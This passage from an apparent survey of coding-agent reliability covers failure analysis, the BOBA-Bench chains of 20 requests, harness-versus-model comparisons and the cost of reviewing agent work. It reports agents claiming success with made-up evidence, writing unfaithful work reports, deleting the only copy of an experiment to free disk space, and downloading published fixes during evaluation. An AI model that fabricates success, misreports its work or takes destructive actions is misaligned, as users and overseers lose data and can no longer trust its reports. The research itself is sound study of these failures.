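The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than paying for a simple mixture of the two models, and 1 means the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's price. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, the method scored 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.153 higher than a version that read only the request. The result shows that the early turns contain useful information, but not that the method would work as well with newer models.

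Reaching a time limit is a simpler sign of poor progress. Zhou and colleagues compared trying the small model first with using an ideal router that had human difficulty ratings for each task. The router sent hard tasks straight to GLM-4.7 and saved 17.9% of GPU-hours, only slightly more than the 16.4% saved by starting with the small model. The small model solved 62% of the easy tasks and 36% of the medium ones, but only 2% of the hard ones. A team with mostly hard tasks would therefore save little by trying the small model first.

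Some routers choose a model at every step. One of them, AgentRouter, reports a 71.8% cost reduction with 97.3% of the best model's quality. But *TurnCost* (2026) points out that AgentRouter's cost calculation includes only the price of the text the models write. It leaves out the price of reading the conversation, which rises when the router changes models and loses the prompt cache. Coding agents reread a long and growing conversation at every step, so their savings could be much smaller.

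## Mistakes that nobody notices

A retry, a switch to a fallback model and a request for help all start with a sign of trouble, such as an error code or a failed test. Often the agent makes a mistake that produces no such sign. Every command appears to work, and the agent reports that the job is done. If the user then asks for another feature, the agent builds it on top of the mistake.

### A website in the wrong folder

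In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, using the harness Terminus-2. At step 2, the model wrote a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The command printed nothing, which is also what happens when `cd` works, so the agent carried on as if it were inside the repository. The search had probably found no repository, in which case the command leaves the agent in the current folder without reporting an error.

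By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong folder. It wrote the whole site there, and no error appeared for the next 16 steps. At step 23 it tried to save the pages with Git and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake 20 steps earlier.

This is one of 1,184 failed runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined step by step. The runs come from 21 pairings of seven models, mostly from 2025, with three harnesses, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Two people read each trajectory, with a draft analysis by Claude Opus 4.6 to start from, and marked three moments:

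- the decisive error, which led to the failure (median step 7);
- the point after which the agent never got back on track (median step 12);
- the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16).

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the agent had usually made its decisive error in the first quarter or so. Within individual runs, the median time left for a repair was a single step, less than the gap between steps 7 and 12, although 239 runs left more than ten. The annotators judged all this with hindsight, and they marked recovery as lost when the agent did not recover, even if it could have.

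### What goes wrong and what happens next

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed and misused it. Most often it acted on an unchecked assumption (30.7%) or ignored a stated requirement (14.9%). A lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of the failures, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest. Misused information was the largest category for all 21 pairings.

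In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder elsewhere. The new folder was inside the administrator's home folder, so the agent probably had administrator rights all along.

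The next table shows what agents mainly did after they could no longer recover. The third column gives each behavior's share of their steps after that point.

| Behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon afterward | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
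| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where this was not the main behavior. In 84% of these cases, they began doing so at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause.

Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. Counting only signals that appeared while the run could still recover, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones.

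### Spotting a failing run early

A second model could monitor the run and raise an alarm. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether the agent could still recover. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while recovery was still possible.

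It is easier for a monitor to recognize a hard task than to tell whether a particular attempt at it is going badly. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, separated these two abilities using 147,002 runs by four pairings of open models and harnesses. They trained several monitors on the early part of each run and tested whether they ranked successful attempts above failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the best-equipped monitor, a small language model, had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. By then, most agents in the largest set of runs had run tests.

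They also simulated stopping the unpromising attempts and restarting with the remaining token budget. In 216 of 224 settings, letting every attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. SWE-Router, described in the previous section, can still be useful because it only has to tell hard tasks from easy ones.

Mistakes are hard to find even with a complete trajectory. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of coding, computer use and scientific analysis. Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never detected it. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model trained on the human labels, did better. Using it to choose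 among several attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, but on SWE-bench only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

Passing the final tests doesn't rule out a serious mistake either. One agent in the study ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

### How far to trust the final report

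A user who lets an agent work unattended may read only its final message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real development sessions with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. A report can describe good work inaccurately, so this figure is not the share of software that was broken.

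In a study of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users objected, 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a missing-table error in a database. The user restarted the server and got the same error. The agent's code threw away every database command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found nine reports that contradicted the record. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the work. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now cover false claims of success in the system cards they publish with new models.

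A program can compare a report with the record. The detector that Yang, He and colleagues built from GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on a measure that averages its *F*<sub>1</sub> scores for accurate and inaccurate reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when it was just asked to find false claims. Such a detector can catch a report that mentions a test the agent never ran, but it may miss an error that left no trace in the record.

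### Twenty requests in a row

A silent miss is work that an agent reports as finished even though it fails the hidden tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens when the user doesn't catch these misses and keeps requesting changes. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made.

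The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code as the previous request left it, and works until it submits the change as finished. Hidden tests then check the new feature and everything that should still work. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed. Ten models attempted each chain of requests eight times, all using mini-swe-agent, a simple open harness.

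In the table, a chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test. It is complete without a slip if every request also passed when the agent submitted it and no later change broke a passing test. The last column shows the share of chains that the model completed at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Without a slip | At least once in eight |
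|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
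| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% |

On average, the models completed 51% of the chains. They completed about 95% of single requests when they started from code that had passed all its tests. The 95% figure comes from a favorable sample, because it excludes the projects where the agent never produced a verified starting point (40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model).

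The share of requests completed within chains, between 66% and 84%, understates how well the agents handled individual requests, because a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request is failing. An agent that makes one mistake at request 5 and never repairs it gets credit for only four of 20 requests, even if it does everything else correctly. Across all ten models, agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests. Another 18.3% counted as incomplete solely because an old failure remained.

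### How small failure rates add up

If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each request, and the requests are independent, its chance of completing 20 in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

The models finished just under 40% of the chains without a mistake. This is close to the prediction partly by luck, since a success rate of 94% per request would predict 29% and a rate of 96% would predict 44%. A better test uses the rate at which each model made its first mistake within the chains, about 3% per request for Opus 5.5 and 6% for Opus 4.8. Over 20 requests, these rates predict that 57% and 29% of chains would have no mistakes, and the actual results on the first attempt were 56% and 28%.

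Ordinary compounding is therefore enough to explain why so few chains are free of slips. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should always make this comparison in benchmarks before attributing failures to task length. They propose predicting the success rate from short stages tested separately, then reporting the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and actual rates. For BOBA-Bench, the prediction of 36% gives a value of about −0.1, so the agents did slightly better than compounding alone predicts. This is a rough estimate because the 95% comes from a favorable sample.

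More chains end up complete (51%) than stay free of slips because agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes by accident or while working on something else. Such repairs are uncommon. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the models' first attempts, 27% passed again later.

Models tend to fail on the same chains, whereas compounding assumes that failures are independent. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and all ten completed another 46. If the models failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group. When two models failed on the same chain, they made their first mistake at the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%.

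Repeating a whole chain therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every chain were equally hard, a 51% success rate would mean at least one success in eight attempts on more than 99% of chains. The actual figure was 71%, and all ten models failed all eight attempts on 19 chains.

### Building on a mistake

A chain drops out of the slip-free count at its first failure, so the count can't show whether a mistake makes later work harder. Cuadron and Gupta tested this separately. They first checked whether agents write code that is hard to extend, by comparing requests built on the agent's own verified code with the same requests built on the developers' code. Success differed by only 1 point on average across eleven models, so agent-written code that had passed the tests was nearly as good a base as the developers' code.

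The next request failed much more often when it built on unchecked code. The table below gives its failure rate for three models. It counts only that request's own tests, so the original mistake doesn't automatically cause a failure.

| What the next request builds on | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code, previous request passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Agent's code with a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
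| Developers' code, same requests as after the misses | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Agent's code with the miss repaired | 5.7% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

Requests that follow a silent miss may be harder, which could explain part of the gap between the first two rows. To check this, each model also received the same requests on correct code (third row). The results suggest that harder requests explain about 9 points of the gap each for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but none of it for Kimi K3. On the same requests, the failure rate was higher after a silent miss than on correct code by 8.7 points for Fable 5, 15.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3. Chance could explain the difference for Fable 5 but not for the other two.

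Failure rates were low after agents repaired a mistake, which suggests that fixing it removes most of the harm. But agents probably repaired the easier mistakes, which may also have done less damage. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code did not help, so the problem was in the code rather than in the agent's memory of the earlier work.

### Why the agents' own checks fail

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent's tests reflect its own misunderstandings, and they may not cover older features at all.

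In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, usually a feature from an earlier request in the same chain. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in Cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, short labels that a programmer writes above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function.

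In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it had no earlier behavior to preserve. It redesigned them so that they worked together but no longer alone. Its own tests of the new feature passed, as did Cleo's existing tests for that part of the library. But two hidden tests from request 8 began failing and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

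In an ordinary project, the tests from request 8 would probably have stayed in the repository, where the agent could run them. In a separate experiment where agents could see earlier tests, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Adding a second agent to review the work did not solve the problem. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished changes, half of them correct and half wrong, and could write and run its own tests. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Opus 5.5, the best of them, accepted 77% of the wrong changes. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40%, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. The three GPT models accepted their own wrong changes much more often than those of other models.

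These were difficult cases, because the agents had already submitted the wrong changes as finished. A reviewer would catch more of the obvious errors that an agent normally fixes before submitting.

### What one message from outside can do

An agent can't ask a person for help with a mistake it hasn't noticed. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tested how much it helps if someone else notices. They reran the chains, and whenever an agent's work on one of the first 19 requests left hidden tests failing, they told it that verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair its work before the next request.

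The repairs raised average completion from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1. The gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. The repairs also caused some damage, as the share of chains in which an agent broke a working feature rose by 3 to 9 points.

Agents fixed more of their misses when the message named the failing tests. Opus 5.5 fixed 17% after one bare message, 29% after up to four, and 45% after one message that named the tests. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 13%, 14% and 37%. Agents also changed more code when the message named the tests, so they broke working features more often.

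Occasional false alarms did little harm. In a version of the experiment where each chain ran in one long conversation, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking.

The hidden tests caught failures that most users would overlook, so a user who sends the same bare message may gain less than 8 points. Each run of the tests cost an estimated tenth of a cent, excluding the cost of writing them, which is likely to be the main expense for a user whose project has few tests.

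### Can coding agents be left alone?

The results support the paper's subtitle, "Why coding agents cannot be left alone", for someone who plans to hand over 20 requests and use the software without checking it. Even Opus 5.5 left at least one hidden test failing in a third of its attempts, and the user could not have reliably identified those attempts from Opus 5.5's own tests or another agent's review.

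The subtitle goes too far as a general statement. Opus 5.5 completed two-thirds of the chains. After five requests, 91% of its chains were still free of slips, and after ten, 75% were. A user who checks the work every few requests takes a much smaller risk than one who waits until the end.

The benchmark may also underestimate the agents. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and people have not yet reviewed those requests. When another model re-examined the suspicious failures, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 (about a sixth) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The agents also started each request without notes from earlier conversations, which a user could easily provide.

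Other limits could make the results too favorable. The projects are all in Python, and half had fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start of their first chain. The tests don't measure whether the code is readable or ready for real users. Three other harnesses, tried with four of the models on 58 chains, did not raise completion, so mini-swe-agent alone doesn't explain the low scores.

Models are also improving quickly on this measure. The completion rate was 39% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, 62% for Opus 5, released in July, and 67% for Opus 5.5, released in September. To finish 90% of 20-request chains without a mistake, a model could still fail on only about 0.5% of requests, roughly a fifth of Opus 5.5's rate.

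## How commercial and open agents compare

BOBA-Bench ran all ten of its models in one open harness. A team choosing an agent has to choose the model, the harness and who runs the model. People use the word "open" for all three choices.

| Choice | What it can remove | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Open harness: anyone can read and change the code | Unexplained changes to prompts and tools | Faults in the connection to a model the harness was not built for |
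| Open weights: anyone can download the model | Retirement of the model, or a new model behind the same name | Differences in precision, parsers and settings between providers |
| Self-hosting: the user runs the model | A provider's outages, rate limits and silent updates | The user's own outages and mistakes, and a smaller model if hardware is limited |

A user can combine these choices freely. OpenAI publishes Codex's code but not the weights of the models Codex normally uses, and many people use open models through a hosted service.

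The connection between harness and model can matter more than either one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a harness that solved 19.1% of a benchmark's tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Vendors' harnesses also use different protocols. *Skill Roulette* (2026) had to send requests through OpenRouter for translation to run an OpenAI model in Claude Code and an Anthropic model in Codex. The translation step adds another place where a tool call can go wrong.

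An open model on a hosted service can also change between runs. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 through OpenRouter but allowed only one provider, because another might have served the model at a different precision. Asking the model about itself is a poor way to detect a change, since DeepSeek gave three different training cutoff dates in repeated checks.

### Eighteen pairings on the same tasks

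In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested agents that were open in all three senses. They ran three small coding models on a single graphics chip and paired each with six open harnesses. Each of the 18 pairings attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once, for 1,800 runs.

In four of the harnesses (OpenCode, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent), the model chooses every action in a loop. AutoCodeRover has the model search the code in one phase and write a patch in the next. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps and never lets the model run commands. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each pairing solved.

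| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover | At least one harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 | 79 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 | 64 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 | 62 |

Changing the harness moved Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate by up to 44 percentage points, Devstral-Small's by 37 and GLM-4.7-Flash's by 28. The ranking of the harnesses also depended on the model, with SWE-agent tying for first place with GLM-4.7-Flash but coming second to last with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

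Chance can't explain gaps as large as the one between 63 and 19, although each pairing ran only once. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks, which correspond to about 1.6 to 4 points on 100 tasks. The difference between 63 and 61 could therefore easily be luck.

The comparison was not entirely fair to every harness, however, because the researchers left out AutoCodeRover's regression tests and Agentless's own checks of its patches. Among the four loop harnesses alone, the largest gaps were 41 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 32 for Devstral-Small and 9 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The harnesses also had different limits on steps and time, some of which the researchers adjusted mid-study because runs were taking too long.

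### How the pairings failed

The 1,100 unsuccessful runs fall into five groups:

| Main failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent went in circles, stalled or used up its budget | 386 | 35.1% |
| Fix was wrong or incomplete | 362 | 32.9% |
| Agent did not check its fix properly | 141 | 12.8% |
| Agent edited none of the right files | 129 | 11.7% |
| Communication or the environment broke down | 82 | 7.5% |

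Two Claude models independently labeled all 1,100 runs and agreed on 784. Claude Sonnet 5 decided the other 316, so the shares are approximate.

The mix of failures depended on the pairing of model and agent. Loops and exhausted budgets caused 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in SWE-agent but only 32% in OpenHands. With the other two models, they caused 35% and 25% of SWE-agent's failures, so neither the model nor the agent alone explains the 95%. Qwen3-Coder-Next also used 87.8 million tokens per solved task in SWE-agent, compared with 15.6 million in OpenHands.

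### Why 79 tasks is an upper bound

With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the six harnesses solved 79 different tasks between them, 16 more than OpenHands, the best single harness, solved alone. To get all 79, a user would have to run every task in all six harnesses and identify a correct patch among the six without the hidden tests.

The 16 extra tasks also don't prove that the harnesses complement one another, because six attempts normally solve more tasks than one, even in a single harness. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Six runs in OpenHands alone would be the right comparison.

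### Do harnesses matter less for stronger models?

In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (April 2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Their findings seem to conflict with the 44-point gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solve rate was 19.4 points higher in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, but the gap was 3.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 differed by only 0.9 points.

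Agents that shared a model also succeeded and failed on the same tasks more often with newer models. They had the same outcome on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 93% with Opus 4.5. Chance explains some of this increase, because two agents that each solve most tasks will often have the same outcome. But given their success rates, the agents would agree by chance on only 49% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67% with Opus 4.5.

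The narrowing of the gap is less clear than the three figures make it look. The 0.9-point gap compares OpenHands with a different harness, Sonar. The 3.8-point gap leaves out EPAM-AI's harness, which also used Claude Sonnet 4 and solved 76.8%, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent. The teams also submitted only one run per task, at different times.

In the study, agents that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). A stronger model could cause both the better working patterns and the better results. Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same amount of testing in two different harnesses, averaging 18.2 actions in one and 20.0 in the other.

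Every agent, commercial or open, failed some of the same tasks. Twelve of these tasks needed changes to no more than ten lines in a single file. In one, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The best agent edited four files of display code, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. In ten of the twelve tasks, including this one, the agents misjudged where in the program to make the fix or how broad it should be.

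### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

In a more controlled test, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not perform clearly better in Claude Code, the company's own agent, than in two open agents. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

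The choice of harness did make a large difference with some models. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a set of 445 tasks. When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

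These results are more consistent with the 44-point gap than they first appear. Both studies tested OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. In the study by Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, the two differed by only 4 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 2 with GLM-4.7-Flash, but by 22 with Devstral-Small. Most of the largest gaps involved SWE-agent and the two harnesses that don't use an open-ended loop, none of which Liu and Han tested. Maintained harnesses usually perform about equally well, but any given pairing of harness and model may have a serious fault.

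Other tests of strong models gave mostly similar results. Arjmandi compared vendors' harnesses with deepagents, an open alternative, on 80 private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in deepagents. With only 80 tasks, the test could have missed a difference of several points. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 25% higher in Codex than in a plain command-line harness, but GPT-5.4 scored only 4% higher.

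A strong model can score much lower in an unsuitable harness. In AppSci-Bench, Opus 5's MMS@3 was about 14 points higher in Claude Code than in the researchers' harness. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the team's harness on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Correcting some grading errors widened the gap.

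The harness also matters more when memory is limited, as it often is for people who host a model themselves. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

### Which agents are steadier

A harness can change how much results vary without changing the best result much. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on 36 research and optimization tasks, three times in each harness. For each model, the average of the best scores differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. But compared with Claude Code, Kimi K2.7 Code's average over all runs was 0.055 higher in its own harness and 0.046 higher in OpenCode, because its weaker runs improved more than its best ones.

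Zhang, Guan and colleagues found the opposite pattern with GLM-5.2. The standard deviation of its score over three runs was 1.0 points in Claude Code, 5.3 in OpenHands and 5.9 in OpenCode. With only three runs per pairing, the two studies together don't show that either commercial or open harnesses are steadier.

There is less evidence on models. *EvoWeb* repeated its evaluation for commercial models but ran the open ones only once, so its results can't be used to compare their stability. BOBA-Bench is more useful because each model attempted every chain eight times in the same harness. The open model GLM-5.3 and the commercial model GPT-6 Astra completed similar shares of chains on average (51% and 53%), but GLM-5.3 completed 76% at least once and GPT-6 Astra only 64%, so GLM-5.3's outcomes varied more between attempts. Claude Fable 5, also commercial, completed 52% on average and 72% at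 least once, which is closer to GLM-5.3 than to GPT-6 Astra.

An agent's results can be steady but poor. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests whether agents can improve qualities such as speed without breaking the software. Codex kept the software working in 62.7% to 68.6% of cases over five rounds. Two other agents averaged only about 5%, which left their results little room to vary.

### Princeton's reliability tracker

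Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure reliability separately from the success rate, along four dimensions:

- consistency, or how similar repeated runs are;
- robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests;
- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how rarely the agent breaks rules and how little harm results.

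The consistency score averages three parts. Outcome consistency, explained in the first section, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of successes in five runs. Trajectory consistency compares the types and order of the agent's actions across runs. Resource consistency falls as costs, time and other resources vary more between runs. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

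Five runs make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and attempts a task *K* times, its expected outcome consistency is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks 15 agents. The leader has a reliability score of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third with a reliability score of 0.85. The last-ranked agent has a reliability score of 0.69 and an accuracy of 16.7%. Its outcome consistency of 0.80 is still the fifth highest, because an agent that nearly always fails produces consistent outcomes.

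Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and hardly at all on GAIA, which asks open-ended research questions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and already ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, so its limited room to improve may explain some of the lag. Predictability and consistency have more room, but outcome consistency in particular has improved little.

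After the first version of the paper, the team updated its results with newer models and a corrected consistency formula. The old formula had given 0 to every task with mixed outcomes. The team also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in an input file or on websites. The tracker doesn't yet include Opus 4.8 or anything newer.

These results are little help in choosing between commercial and open coding agents. Neither benchmark is mainly about coding, all 15 models are commercial, and the researchers used one harness per benchmark. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex in future work.

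### Commercial and open models

The choice of model matters more than whether the harness is open. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of 45 in every harness, while the best open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved at most 27. Opus 5.5 is one of the strongest commercial models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is smaller and cheaper, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of openness.

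The size of commercial models' lead over open ones depends heavily on the test. Vals AI ran many models in one simple harness on SWE-bench Verified and found commercial models generally ahead. But the open DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the easiest tasks and 95% of the next group, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 (98% and 97%). Scores on this benchmark are now so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the leading models well.

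The gap is much larger on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which has 60 tasks that test engineering judgment, such as choosing a system's design and spotting hidden risks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52.2% and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%. Google's commercial Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly below Kimi, so commercial models do not always do better than open ones.

In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers professional work in many fields, Kimi K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code tied with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at 43.4%. The two entries differ in both model and harness, so one model could be stronger than the other but run in a weaker harness.

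Other differences can distort such comparisons:

- **Several models in one agent.** SWE-rebench suggests that Claude Code may have scored lower with Opus 4.5 because it passed some of the work to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **Effort settings.** The default effort on October 10, 2026 was medium for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code but low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, according to *Skill Roulette*.
- **Time limits.** In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the 20-minute limit had already produced a correct patch. Graders who count every timeout as a failure would penalize slower agents more.
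- **Access to the answers.** When Liu and Han's early runs had internet access, the agent downloaded the published fix in 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs.
- **Token use.** In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of Zhao, Poskitt and Lo's 100 tasks, compared with 70 for GPT-5 in a separate leaderboard submission. But it used 15.6 million tokens per solved task, against an estimated 1.0 million for GPT-5. An equal token budget would probably have widened the gap.

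An open harness is therefore a reasonable choice even for a commercial model, provided the team tests that exact pairing. Self-hosting an open-weight model gives the team more control over changes, but these models currently succeed less often on difficult work than the best commercial ones. The team can measure the difference on its own tasks by running both candidates several times with the same budget.

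## What real work shows about readiness for autonomous use

How reliable an agent must be before it can work unattended depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the temperature app from the first section was meant for a demonstration and doesn't start, the user deletes the folder and asks again. If an agent makes a mistake in an online shop's payment code, the shop may charge customers the wrong amount for days before anyone notices.

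### The price of an unnoticed mistake

A team can estimate when checking the agent's work is worth the money. Let *m* be the share of tasks in which the agent leaves a mistake that nobody notices, *L* the average cost of such a mistake, and *r* the cost of having a person review one task. If the reviewer catches every mistake, skipping the review saves money when

$$mL < r.$$

Suppose a review takes an hour and costs $60. In a disposable prototype, a mistake might waste $50 of somebody's time, so reviewing costs more than it saves even if every prototype contains a mistake. In production software that people already rely on, a mistake might cost $50,000. Skipping the review then saves money only if the agent leaves unnoticed mistakes in fewer than 0.12% of tasks, or about one in 830.

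Current agents are well above that rate. In the chains of 20 requests described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 made its first mistake at a rate of about 3% per request, and it submitted the faulty work as finished. At 3%, a review pays for itself if the average mistake costs more than $2,000, or more than $4,000 if the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes.

The success rate alone doesn't determine *m*. An agent that fails a third of its tasks but reports every failure leaves no unnoticed mistakes, while one that fails 3% and always reports success leaves them in 3% of its tasks. Consistency matters too, because a team can learn not to assign tasks an agent always fails but can't predict occasional failures.

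### What a time horizon measures

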